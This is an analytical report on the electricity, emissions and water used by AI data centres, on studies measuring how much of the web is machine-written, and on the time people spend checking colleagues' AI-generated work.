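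Agents could use a lot of it. For the chips alone, the IEA gives 0.05 Wh for a simple text answer from a medium-sized open model and 50 Wh for an agent that uses a reasoning model, a thousand times as much. It derived the figure for agents from tests of reasoning and an assumed four to six calls to the model, so this is only a guide to the order of magnitude. But Hausfather's logs also suggest a multiple in the hundreds. At the rate he recorded over eight weeks, he would use about 1,100 kilowatt-hours a year. Fewer than half a million people with his habits would use as much electricity as all of ChatGPT's text messages:

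0.53 TWh ÷ 1,110 kWh ≈ 480,000 people

Ten million such people would use 11 TWh. That is only 2% of what data centres used in 2025, so even many heavy individual users wouldn't account for the gap by themselves. But companies can run far more agents than individuals can, without a person typing each prompt.

Reading speed limits the use of chat but not of agents, which can process millions of tokens while their users are asleep. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) says that the electricity data centres now use could generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. A rough check supports this. At 0.34 Wh per answer, 485 TWh a year would power about 650 answers a day for each of some six billion adults, and reading them would take each person nearly ten hours a day.

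### Do cheaper prompts lead to more electricity use?

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by a factor of at least ten each year recently. It describes this as faster than any efficiency improvement in the history of energy. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures applied to all the work those data centres did, the amount of work must have grown 15-fold:

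1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15

Work here is measured in the previous year's tasks, so a single agent job may count as hundreds of short answers. According to the IEA, the main AI companies reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over about a year. If the amount of work grew 15-fold, work per user grew about fivefold.

The figure of 15 is probably too high. A tenfold improvement in the efficiency of short text answers doesn't mean that companies trained models or made videos ten times more efficiently. The IEA also reports that leading AI chips do 30 to 40% more work per watt each year, and that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Together, those trends improve efficiency nearly fourfold a year. That would imply about six times as much work rather than 15, so use grew faster than efficiency under either estimate.

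Economists measure the rebound effect as a share of the expected saving:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a company uses 100 megawatt-hours a day and halves the energy each prompt needs. If people sent the same number of prompts, it would save 50 megawatt-hours a day. If the lower cost leads people to send 60% more prompts, the company uses 80 and saves only 20. The rebound, which is the share of the expected saving lost to extra use, is then 60%. If people send two and a half times as many prompts, the company uses 125 and the rebound is 150%. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency increases total energy use in this way, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

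The IEA thinks something like this is happening in AI, because efficiency lowers costs and makes more capable tools available to more people. Its figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because models also improved, companies added them to existing products, and hundreds of millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. Some of that growth would have happened even if prompts had stayed as expensive as they were.

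Better evidence would come from price changes unrelated to changes in quality. OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna in July 2026 is a possible test. If Luna's energy use per token had also fallen by 80%, customers would have had to use five times as many tokens to cancel the energy saving. OpenAI could compare Luna's traffic before and after the cut with that of a similar model whose price didn't change. An even better test would give a randomly chosen group of customers the lower price first. Researchers would also need to check whether those customers had moved their work from another model, which wouldn't be new use.

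Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so a lower cost per prompt can't make their prompts cheaper, but it can lead OpenAI to raise the limits on free accounts, offer longer reasoning or put AI in more places. The router that OpenAI introduced and later withdrew shows how much such a decision can change what people use. Much of any rebound in AI may therefore come from companies deciding what to give away, which a survey of users' habits would miss.

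In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, companies choose smaller models and improve them faster. Data centres use 868 TWh in 2030, 8% less than the 945 TWh in the central projection. Both projections assume the same demand for AI, so the saving doesn't account for the rebound. It would be smaller if lower costs led to more use.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use are fairly close for 2030 but vary widely for 2035. The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under existing and announced policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). That is slightly more than the agency's central projection from earlier in the year. In the same month, the research company BloombergNEF forecast 2,354 TWh for 2035,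 or 7% of the world's electricity, in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026).

| Forecast | 2030, TWh | 2035, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, slow adoption and local obstacles | 833 | 942 |
| IEA, high efficiency | 868 | 1,013 |
| IEA, central projection | 945 | 1,193 |
| IEA, strong adoption | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| IEA in November 2026, reported by Euronews | about 1,000 | – |
| BloombergNEF | – | 2,354 |

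BloombergNEF's figure for 2035 is almost twice the IEA's central one and well above the IEA's highest. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects that demand will almost quadruple, which suggests a starting point of around 600 TWh rather than the IEA's 485 TWh. BloombergNEF may use a later starting year or count more facilities.

They may also disagree about how fast companies can build. The IEA barely changed its central projection for 2030 despite a surge in investment, because builders can't get equipment quickly enough. A transformer takes two to three years to arrive and a gas turbine about five, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. Memory chips are also scarce, and analysts think the shortage will limit new AI servers to about 25 gigawatts a year through 2027. These shortages should ease after 2030, so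 the IEA calls its figures for 2035 exploratory.

BloombergNEF's forecasts of power demand from American data centres have risen quickly. In July 2026 it projected that they would need 194 gigawatts by 2035, or 20% of the country's power (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Its figure had been 106 gigawatts seven months earlier and about 78 in April 2025. A week after the July forecast, a BloombergNEF model based on chips gave 207 gigawatts by 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). The July forecast was about two and a half times the one from 15 months earlier, so the figure could easily change again, in either direction.

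Figures in gigawatts often describe the most power data centres could draw at once. The world had 114 gigawatts of installed data-centre capacity in 2025, which would have used about 1,000 TWh at full power all year. In the IEA's model, it ran at 48% on average and used 485 TWh. Converting a capacity forecast directly into electricity use may therefore give double the right answer.

### Emissions, and the savings that might offset them

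The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity generation worldwide. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. At Masley's figure of 0.28 g each, ChatGPT's text messages cause about 0.44 million tonnes a year, or about 0.25% of the data centres' current total. The 0.28 g also includes training and hardware, so the messages' true share of data centres' electricity emissions is probably lower.

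The total could rise well above that projection if companies burn gas beside their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection. BloombergNEF estimates that American on-site gas plants would emit the equivalent of 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if companies built every project they have announced. That is almost as much as the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2035. BloombergNEF puts the increase in emissions at only 10% of what the American power sector emitted in 2025, presumably because the same data centres would otherwise cause emissions by using the grid.

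Companies probably won't build all of them. Satellite images suggest that only about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building, according to the IEA. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. BloombergNEF is more worried that companies may keep running the plants after a grid connection arrives. Many are meant to be temporary, but once a company has paid for a plant, running it may remain the cheaper choice for years.

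Data centres can also bring clean power onto the grid. Technology companies accounted for around 40% of the renewable electricity that companies worldwide contracted to buy in 2025, according to the IEA. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) attributes record additions of American clean power partly to data-centre demand and partly to tax credits, although gas is competing for the same customers. Some of the wind and solar farms might not exist without the data centres, which complicates Joshi's argument that new data centres use up clean electricity that would otherwise replace coal and gas. To know the effect on emissions, we would need to know how many of the farms would not have been built otherwise, and whether they produce power when the data centres need it.

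Supporters of AI also expect it to save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI, including better control of vehicles, steelworks and cement plants, could save 13.5 exajoules (about 3,750 TWh) a year by 2035 if whole industries adopted them. That would be more energy than Indonesia uses now, and three times the electricity that data centres use in the agency's central projection for 2035.

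This is a potential saving, not a forecast, and the IEA leaves it out of its main energy scenarios. Companies would first have to collect better data, hire people with the right skills and replace equipment that can't connect to a network. AI could also increase energy use by speeding up economic growth. The same report estimates that increase at 6 to 19 exajoules in 2035, which could cancel anywhere from less than half of the saving to all of it. The agency warns against combining these figures into one net effect, because some are much more uncertain than others.

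The savings also have little to do with chatbots, and Beyond Fossil Fuels found the same of similar claims. A steelworks, for example, could keep its furnace software even if people stopped using chatbots. According to the IEA, specialised models also typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest models.

### A small share of the world and a large share of a town

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but 20 to 30% in some of the states, cities and regions where they cluster, the IEA reports. According to the IEA, they account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in worldwide electricity demand to 2030, but almost half of the growth in the United States, more than half in Japan and as much as a fifth in Malaysia.

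Joshi's argument about a grid that has to get cleaner is therefore stronger in some countries than in others. In the United States, electricity demand would grow only about half as fast without new data centres, so new wind and solar farms could replace more fossil fuel. Air conditioning and industry also add to American demand, which the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts will rise by close to 2% in 2026. Worldwide, data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in demand.

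Chat is still a small part of the growth in American data centres' electricity use. In the IEA's central projection, that use rises from 224 TWh in 2025 to 426 TWh in 2030, an increase of 202 TWh. ChatGPT's messages worldwide use half a terawatt-hour, equal to about a quarter of one per cent of the increase.

Companies also tend to build new data centres near cities and other data centres. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. More than half of the world's planned capacity is in existing clusters, which have fast networks and skilled workers, but the grid there may already be under strain.

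Requests to connect data centres to the grid can disrupt planning even if the data centres are never built. Companies wanting to build them in the Canadian province of Alberta asked for 16 gigawatts, more than the province uses at its peak, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 gigawatts. In Texas, where record demand is 85 gigawatts, large customers had asked for over 230 gigawatts by January 2026, up from 63 gigawatts about 13 months earlier. About three-quarters of the earlier requests were for data centres. The IEA, which reports both cases, doubts that companies will build more than a limited share of these projects, and the collapse in requests after Ohio's new tariff supports that. But grid operators have to study the requests before they know which are serious.

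### When electricity bills rise

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills. Power stations and cables cost much the same whether customers use them heavily or lightly, and paying for them usually takes 40 to 60% of the total cost of an electricity system, according to the IEA. Consider an invented utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year that sells 10 TWh. Each kilowatt-hour has to cover

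$1 billion ÷ 10 billion kWh = 10 cents

A data centre then buys 1 TWh a year. If the utility has capacity to spare, the same costs are spread over 11 TWh and the charge drops to 9.1 cents. If it has to spend another $200 million a year on power stations and lines, the charge rises to 10.9 cents. If the extra spending is $100 million a year, the charge stays at 10 cents. The effect on the charge therefore depends on how much new equipment the data centre requires and whether it pays for that equipment itself.

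Utilities build enough capacity for the hours of highest demand, so much of it sits idle at other times. Data centres use electricity fairly steadily, which helps spread the fixed costs. But their operators often reserve a much larger connection than they use at first, because they install computers gradually and worry that they won't get more power later. A utility may then build capacity years before it is needed.

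The IEA compared changes in demand and in inflation-adjusted prices from 2019 to 2024 and found only a weak relationship. American states where demand grew faster generally didn't have larger price rises, and in much of the European Union prices rose while demand was flat or falling. However, the comparison doesn't control for fuel prices or taxes, and it ends before most of the recent growth in AI. A state average can also hide a sharp price increase near a cluster.

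The clearest warning comes from PJM, which runs the grid for a large part of the eastern United States, including the data-centre cluster in northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available in a future year. Prices reached the permitted maximum in successive auctions, and the market's independent monitor named forecasts of data-centre demand as a key cause. The IEA notes that long waits to connect new power stations and PJM's lower reliability ratings for some gas plants also contributed. PJM's forecasts may count the same data centre more than once, because developers apply in several places.

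Such auctions can raise bills before a new data centre starts answering prompts. Prices in them depend on the demand planners expect, so a user who sends fewer messages this month does not lower the price. In Texas, which has no such auctions, traders in March 2026 were paying about the same for power in 2030 as for power in the nearer future, after adjusting for the seasons. They apparently expected that new solar, wind and batteries would keep up with demand, or that many of the planned data centres would never open.

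Data centres could avoid much of the cost by using less power when the grid is most strained. The IEA calculates that if they could cut back for 0.1% to 1% of the year (9 to 88 hours), existing electricity systems would have room for all the new data-centre capacity it expects by 2035. Operators could switch to batteries, move work to another region or postpone training, though they can't delay answers to chatbot users in the same way. The obstacles are mostly commercial. Contracts may penalise interruptions, some landlords don't know what their tenants' computers are doing, and leaving AI chips idle costs far more than the electricity it saves.

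### Water in dry places

Electricity can come from hundreds of kilometres away, but a town's water usually comes from rivers and wells nearby. A world total is therefore even less informative about water than about power. At Google's figure of 0.26 ml of water per prompt, ChatGPT's 4.3 billion daily messages would evaporate about 400 million litres a year at data centres. Google's data centres in one small Oregon city used more than three times that in 2021.

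Officials in The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people on the dry side of the Cascade Mountains, went to court to stop The Oregonian newspaper from seeing how much water Google used, then gave up and released the records in 2022. Google had used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021. That was more than a quarter of all the water the city supplied, and nearly three times what Google had used five years earlier. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so chatbots weren't responsible, but the records show how large a share of a city's water a few data centres can use.

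The records don't show that residents ran short of water. Google had agreed to pay $28.5 million towards expanding the city's water system and to hand over some groundwater rights. Whether that is a good deal depends on whether the wells and streams have enough water in dry years. Residents couldn't judge the deal without the records.

Defenders of data centres often point out that golf courses use far more water, which is true in Maricopa County, Arizona, the desert county around Phoenix. Circle of Blue, a news organisation that covers water, projected that the county's data centres would use 905 million gallons in 2025. The county's golf courses use about 29 billion gallons a year, 32 times as much. That is almost 4% of the county's water, compared with about 0.12% for data centres. Closing a tenth of the golf courses would save about three times as much water as closing every data centre.

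The figure for data centres leaves out water used at power stations. If including it raised the total nearly eightfold, as it does in Masley's estimate for a prompt, data centres would use about a quarter as much water as golf, though some of it would come from other places. Golf courses can also use treated wastewater, while many data centres take drinking water. The comparison still favours data centres in Maricopa County, but it doesn't apply to The Dalles, where Google's share of the city's supply was more than 200 times as large as data centres' share in Maricopa.

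Cooling a data centre with air or with liquid in a closed loop evaporates little or no water, but in hot weather it generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Evaporative cooling may do less harm in a wet region with a coal-fired grid, but in a desert with plenty of solar power it makes more sense to use the extra electricity and save water.

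## How much machine-written text is online, and how much of it is read

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers counted different things. The result depends on whether they counted websites or individual pages, whether they included the many pages older than ChatGPT, and whether they counted pages where a writer used a language model only to tidy a paragraph.

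### Articles, sites and pages

The highest estimate is for new articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* analyzed 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. Each article had at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite ran them through three AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text, and averaged the results. Within a year of ChatGPT's launch, 36% of new articles were mostly machine-written. The share reached 49.6% in early 2025 and has barely changed since; it was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

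Graphite is a marketing agency that sells help with appearing in search results. It has published the detectors' results without the articles' URLs, so outsiders can check its arithmetic but not its sample.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, counted new websites rather than articles. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took at most one page per site and ran its longest paragraph through Pangram, a commercial detector. By mid-2025 about 35% of the new sites were machine-written or machine-assisted. Each site counts equally in this study, whereas a site with 20,000 articles can supply many of the articles in Graphite's. Both studies count at least some machine-assisted text, so the gap between their figures probably comes mostly from what they sampled.

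Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs that a model had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. But only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew's account of its method, so the 35% comes from at most 1,500 pages, which may not be typical of the web.

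The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that 24% contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. Its estimate for English pages was 33%, more than three times Pew's 10% for the month before, although both teams used Common Crawl and a free version of Pangram. One reason for the gap is that Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which make up about two-fifths of the archive. They also corrected for the detector's errors, which Pew didn't. They estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of all English pages if they included the short ones and analysed the full text. That is still above Pew's figure, so other differences, such as how the teams decided when to flag a page, must also matter.

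*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 pages from each of 117,000 sites and classified 21% of the sites first archived in early 2026 as mostly machine-written.

| Study | What it counted | What counts as machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Most of the article written or assisted by a model | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | Written or assisted by a model | 35% |
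| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by a model | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by a model | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | Written or edited by a model | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text, August 2026 | Written or edited by a model | 24% |
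| He and colleagues | English-language sites first archived in early 2026 | Most of the site | 21% |

### What a detector's mistakes do to the figures

A detector can flag text that a person wrote, which is called a false positive, or it can miss text that a model wrote. Let t be the true share of machine-written pages, s the proportion of them that the detector catches, and f the proportion of human-written pages it wrongly flags. Then

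measured share = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 90 machine-written pages and 45 human-written ones, so the measured share is 13.5% instead of 10%, and a third of the flagged pages are human-written. If none of the pages were machine-written, the measured share would still be 5%. If half were, it would be 47.5%, slightly too low. As machine-written text becomes more common, false positives distort the estimate less and misses distort it more.

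Graphite found that its three detectors wrongly flagged 1.4 to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed an average of 0.1 to 2% of articles that Graphite had generated with recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. Detector error therefore hardly matters, provided the detectors do as well on published articles as on Graphite's test articles. Graphite didn't test machine drafts that a person had edited.

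Ordinary web pages can be much harder to classify than test articles. Visokay and colleagues set the free version of the detector Pangram to flag 1% of human-written English text in a standard test set. It then flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, probably because the detector was reacting to page templates rather than the writing. A system built by He and colleagues, which uses another free detector called Binoculars, classified a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written. Binoculars flags text that a language model can easily predict, and the Bible appears often in training data.

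Visokay and colleagues used the old pages to estimate the false-positive rate and correct for it. They give a range of 22.9 to 24.4% for August 2026, but this is too narrow if detectors behave differently on new pages in ways the team didn't allow for. When they assumed the detectors' accuracy hadn't changed since 2022, the estimate rose to 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a small trial that let the false-positive rate change gradually, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed.

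### Has the growth stopped?

Graphite suggests that the share of machine-written articles levelled off because publishers found that they do badly in search. That would be a good reason to stop, but Graphite offers no evidence from publishers. The share may also have levelled off because everyone who wanted to publish this way had started by early 2025.

Another possibility is that detectors are missing more of the newest text. Suppose the true share of machine-written articles rose from 50% to 60%, while detectors went from catching 99% of them to catching 82%. With a false-positive rate of 1.7%, the measured share would be about 50% both times.

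Something like this has happened to Binoculars. The system used by He and colleagues recognised almost all of the 45 sites they made with the website builder Wix in April 2025. In September 2026, after Wix had overhauled its builder, they made 67 more and the system recognised none of them. They think newer models may explain why their estimate for new sites dipped after reaching 25% in early 2025. Newer models are a less likely explanation for Graphite's plateau, because one of its three detectors, the commercial tool Pangram, correctly identified all 660 blog posts that He and colleagues sampled from Wix sites.

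The machine-written share has kept rising in counts that combine old and new pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In Pew's data, the share of .com pages with signs of machine writing rose by 0.8 points in the first half of 2025, 1.2 in the second half and 2.7 in the first half of 2026.

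The machine-written share of all pages can keep rising even if the share of new pages holds steady. Suppose an archive has 1,000 pages, 100 of them machine-written. If people add 200 pages and half are machine-written, the share rises from 10% to 16.7%. If they add another 200 in the same proportion, it rises to 21.4%. The second increase is smaller than the first, whereas the increases in Pew's data got larger. That may be because people are publishing machine-written pages faster or rewriting old pages with models. The share may also still be growing among pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as those that advertise a service. Graphite's plateau may therefore hold for articles but not for the web as a whole.

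Some evidence suggests that machine writing increases how much a site publishes. A study by He and colleagues compared how many new pages an archive saved from older sites that appeared in search results, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The number rose to 2.3 times its earlier level for a typical site that is now mostly machine-written, and fell to 0.7 times for a typical site that isn't. These figures depend on how often the archive visited each site, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

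### Machine-written text and bad text

None of these studies measured how much care people took over their text or whether it was useful to readers. The wider definitions include pages that aren't low-quality, such as one whose author wrote it in her second language and asked a chatbot to correct the grammar.

Some of the sites that He and colleagues found almost certainly publish low-quality text. One group of 18 sites, all earning money through the same advertising account, had more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credited all of its articles to a single invented author. Another site's car-maintenance guides each began with a stray piece of formatting code, apparently left over from the model's answer, so it seems nobody had read even the first line. But many of the mostly machine-written sites belonged to businesses such as plumbers and heating contractors.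 Some were little more than a description of the service and an appointment form, and customers may not care who wrote the description.

He and colleagues found a clear financial motive behind 80% of the mostly machine-written sites in their web sample and 60% of the others. This helps explain why people publish machine-written text, but it doesn't measure how bad the text is, and people were writing filler to attract search traffic long before ChatGPT. There can't be more low-quality machine-written text than machine-written text overall, but nobody has measured what share of it is low-quality.

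### More alike and more cheerful

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common worries about machine-written text by checking whether each problem was worse in months when more of the new sites were machine-written. Two of the six problems were worse in those months. Texts were more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56).

To compare meanings, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 for identical meanings. Pairs of machine-written pages averaged 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 for pairs of other pages, but both scores are close to zero because two random web pages have very little in common. The difference in tone was larger, with an average positivity score of 0.70 for machine-written pages and 0.34 for the others.

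The monthly correlations are weak evidence about causes. The machine-written share rose through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also be correlated with it. Comparing machine-written pages directly with other pages avoids that problem, but the differences may partly reflect the kind of page, because businesses use machine writing more than hobbyists do and advertisements tend to be cheerful and alike whoever writes them.

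The researchers found no significant increase in factual errors, although 75% of the Americans they surveyed thought they were encountering more of them. The study therefore gives no reason to think that machine writing has made the web less accurate, but it was too small to detect a moderate decline. Fifty people each checked claims from five pages, so the sample had at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With no more than five claims per page, that is at most 38 claims a month. If 5% of claims were false, the checkers would find about two false claims a month, and a rise to three would be impossible to tell from chance.

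The study also found no significant loss of variety in style, although 83% of those surveyed believed it was happening. It measured style by how many three-character sequences two texts share, which could easily miss a common tone or favourite turns of phrase. Bestvater and colleagues counted such habits directly. In the first half of 2026, em dashes were about twice as common on newly published pages as in early 2023, and the use of words typical of model-written text, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled. However, the result for vocabulary depends heavily on the starting point. Measured from the second half of 2023, the use of those words rose by only about a fifth, while em dashes increased even more than when measured from early 2023. Some stylistic habits are therefore spreading, but this doesn't establish that individual voices are disappearing.

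Dolezal and colleagues found no significant sign of the other two problems either, which were fewer links to sources and more padding.

### How often people come across it

Machine-written articles waste readers' time only if people open them. Graphite says, citing another of its own studies, that these articles largely don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. It didn't measure how many visits they get, but suspects they get fewer than human-written ones. Graphite is an agency that sells help with search, so it has something to gain if people believe that cheap machine-written articles don't work, although it also builds AI tools for marketing.

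Independent evidence from He and colleagues points the other way, at least for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In 2025 they searched for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles. At least one result from a mostly machine-written site appeared in the top ten for 44% of searches and in the top 20 for 64%. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. Google may filter them more strictly, and how-to searches may return more of them than other searches do.

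About 7.5% of the roughly 200,000 results came from sites that the researchers identified as mostly machine-written. They found 2,470 such sites, which appeared an average of 6.1 times each, or about 15,000 times in total. The true share is probably higher, because nearly half of the results came from sites without enough suitable pages to classify, and Binoculars misses text from newer models.

Links between sites give another rough guide to how much of this text is read. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six groups by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. Machine-written or machine-edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Yahoo and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least connected, which includes many small-business and personal sites. The two least connected groups accounted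 for almost four-fifths of the growth in such text since 2021.

PageRank can also represent how much time someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Weighting the six groups this way gives a machine-written share of roughly 16 to 21%, compared with 24% when every page counts equally. But real people don't click at random, and they spend much of their time on social media and in apps, which Common Crawl mostly can't reach. A machine-written post there may have far more readers than a page on an obscure website.

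None of these studies counted visits, so they can't show how much time people spend reading machine-written text. They do show that people are publishing a great deal of it and that the amount is growing, but that doesn't necessarily mean readers are flooded with it. Someone who looks at ten search results will still look at ten if the web doubles in size. She loses time only if worse pages get into those ten, or if she has to spend longer deciding which to trust. Forum moderators and journal editors have less protection, because no search engine filters their submissions and somebody has to look at each one.

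## Who loses time to other people's machine-written work

A language model cuts the time it takes to write a page much more than the time it takes to check one. Suppose the owner of a holiday flat spends two minutes having a chatbot write an advertisement, which wrongly says that the flat has a sea view and a beach nearby. The letting agent then spends an hour finding these errors. If the owner had written the advertisement herself, she would have put down what she knew, and the agent would have had little to check.

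*The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, quotes a project lead at a software company whose AI note-taker left out assigned tasks and invented others from passing remarks. Some people also participated less in meetings because they expected to get the notes afterwards, so fewer of them could spot the mistakes. Another worker had begun wording requests to a colleague like prompts, assuming she would only paste them into a chatbot.

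Checking takes so long, according to Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, because a checker doesn't know whether the text contains a mistake, where it might be or what it would look like, whereas a writer usually knows when a draft is good enough. Whether AI is worth the trouble at work depends on how much time the sender saves and how many people have to check the text, so Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, is wrong to conclude from Feigh's account that it isn't.

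### Thirty minutes saved and forty lost

If a sender saves s minutes and each of n readers loses r minutes, then

net saving = s − n × r

Say a manager saves 30 minutes by sending out a chatbot's report unedited, and each of 20 readers spends two extra minutes working out what it means:

30 − (20 × 2) = −10 minutes

The manager saves half an hour, but the group as a whole loses ten minutes. With 15 readers the group would break even, and with five it would gain 20 minutes.

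The manager could also spend ten of the 30 minutes saved cutting and correcting the report. If the readers then lost no time, the group would gain 20 minutes, because one check by the sender would replace 20 checks by the readers. But a busy manager may not bother, because those ten minutes would benefit other people. If the model's unedited report were clearer than the manager's own version, and each reader saved a minute, the group would gain 50 minutes.

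Language models can make text quicker to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with rewrites by language models. The rewrites tended to be shorter and to take slightly less time to read in total, although each word took longer. However, reading time doesn't include time spent checking facts, and a rewrite starts from something a person has already thought through.

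Senders can save less time than people expect. In the experiment described in *Reactive Writers* (2026), the median time spent on a short essay was 213 seconds with an AI assistant suggesting text and 237 seconds without one. Participants with the assistant had its suggestions on screen for almost two minutes and took about 31% of their text from it. If one reader lost half a minute, that would outweigh the 24 seconds saved. Someone who pastes in a whole answer saves far more time, but probably knows less about what is in it.

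### Workslop in offices

Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to move a task forward. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports their online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. In the survey, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time. They estimated that each incident cost them an hour and 56 minutes. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company with 10,000 employees, 4,000 of them affected, that comes to

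$186 × 12 × 4,000 ≈ $8.9 million a year

BetterUp calls the $8.9 million a floor because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff who quit. But it is probably much too high as an estimate of lost time. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp scientist, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that the nearly two hours were only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. People would have spent the rest of that time on a colleague's work anyway. Counting only the extra 20 minutes reduces the $8.9 million to about $1.5 million, and that figure still doesn't subtract the time the senders saved. If a sender saved half an hour and only one person had to deal with the result, the company gained ten minutes.

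The survey also relies on people's memories and on their guesses about which work came from a model. In the experiments Dibia cites, people could barely tell machine-written self-descriptions from human ones, so some of the reported workslop may be ordinary bad work. The estimates also don't fit together well. Respondents put workslop at 15.4% of the work they received. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites 3.4 hours a month spent dealing with it, apparently from the same research. At nearly two hours per incident, that is fewer than two incidents a month. If those incidents made up 15.4% of the work received, the average worker would receive only about 11 pieces of work a month, which seems far too few for an office job.

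Surveys are a better way to find out what people think of the senders. About 42% of BetterUp's respondents considered a colleague who sent workslop less trustworthy, and 32% wouldn't want to work with that person again. BetterUp recommends its own coaching platform as part of the solution, so it has an interest in companies taking the problem seriously.

More recent surveys also find that people spend a lot of time correcting AI output. Walla's *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), an Israeli report on an international study, says about 66% of workers had to spend extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. This doesn't show a rise from BetterUp's 40%, because BetterUp asked only about the past month. In a survey of 3,200 leaders and employees by the software company Workday, summarised by SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, correcting AI-generated work used up about 37%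 of the time that AI saved. Only 14% of employees consistently saw a net benefit, but the average still implies that people kept about six of every ten hours saved. Heavy users of AI did a disproportionate share of the checking, so much of the work fell to people who had chosen to use it.

Tobi Lütke, who runs the online-shopping company Shopify, has complained about people passing unreviewed AI output to coworkers. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) also reports that demand for AI clean-up is rising on freelance marketplaces. A company that hires a freelancer gets a bill for the lost time, but nobody records the time a salaried colleague spends on the same work.

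### Curl's false bugs and real ones

The best record of what happens outside offices comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that devices and services run up to 30 billion copies of it. When somebody reports a possible security flaw, a team of seven experienced maintainers looks into it. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, says that assessing a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves more than one maintainer. Most open-source projects have far fewer people. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports Stenberg's remark that the median project has one maintainer, and many maintainers work in their spare time.

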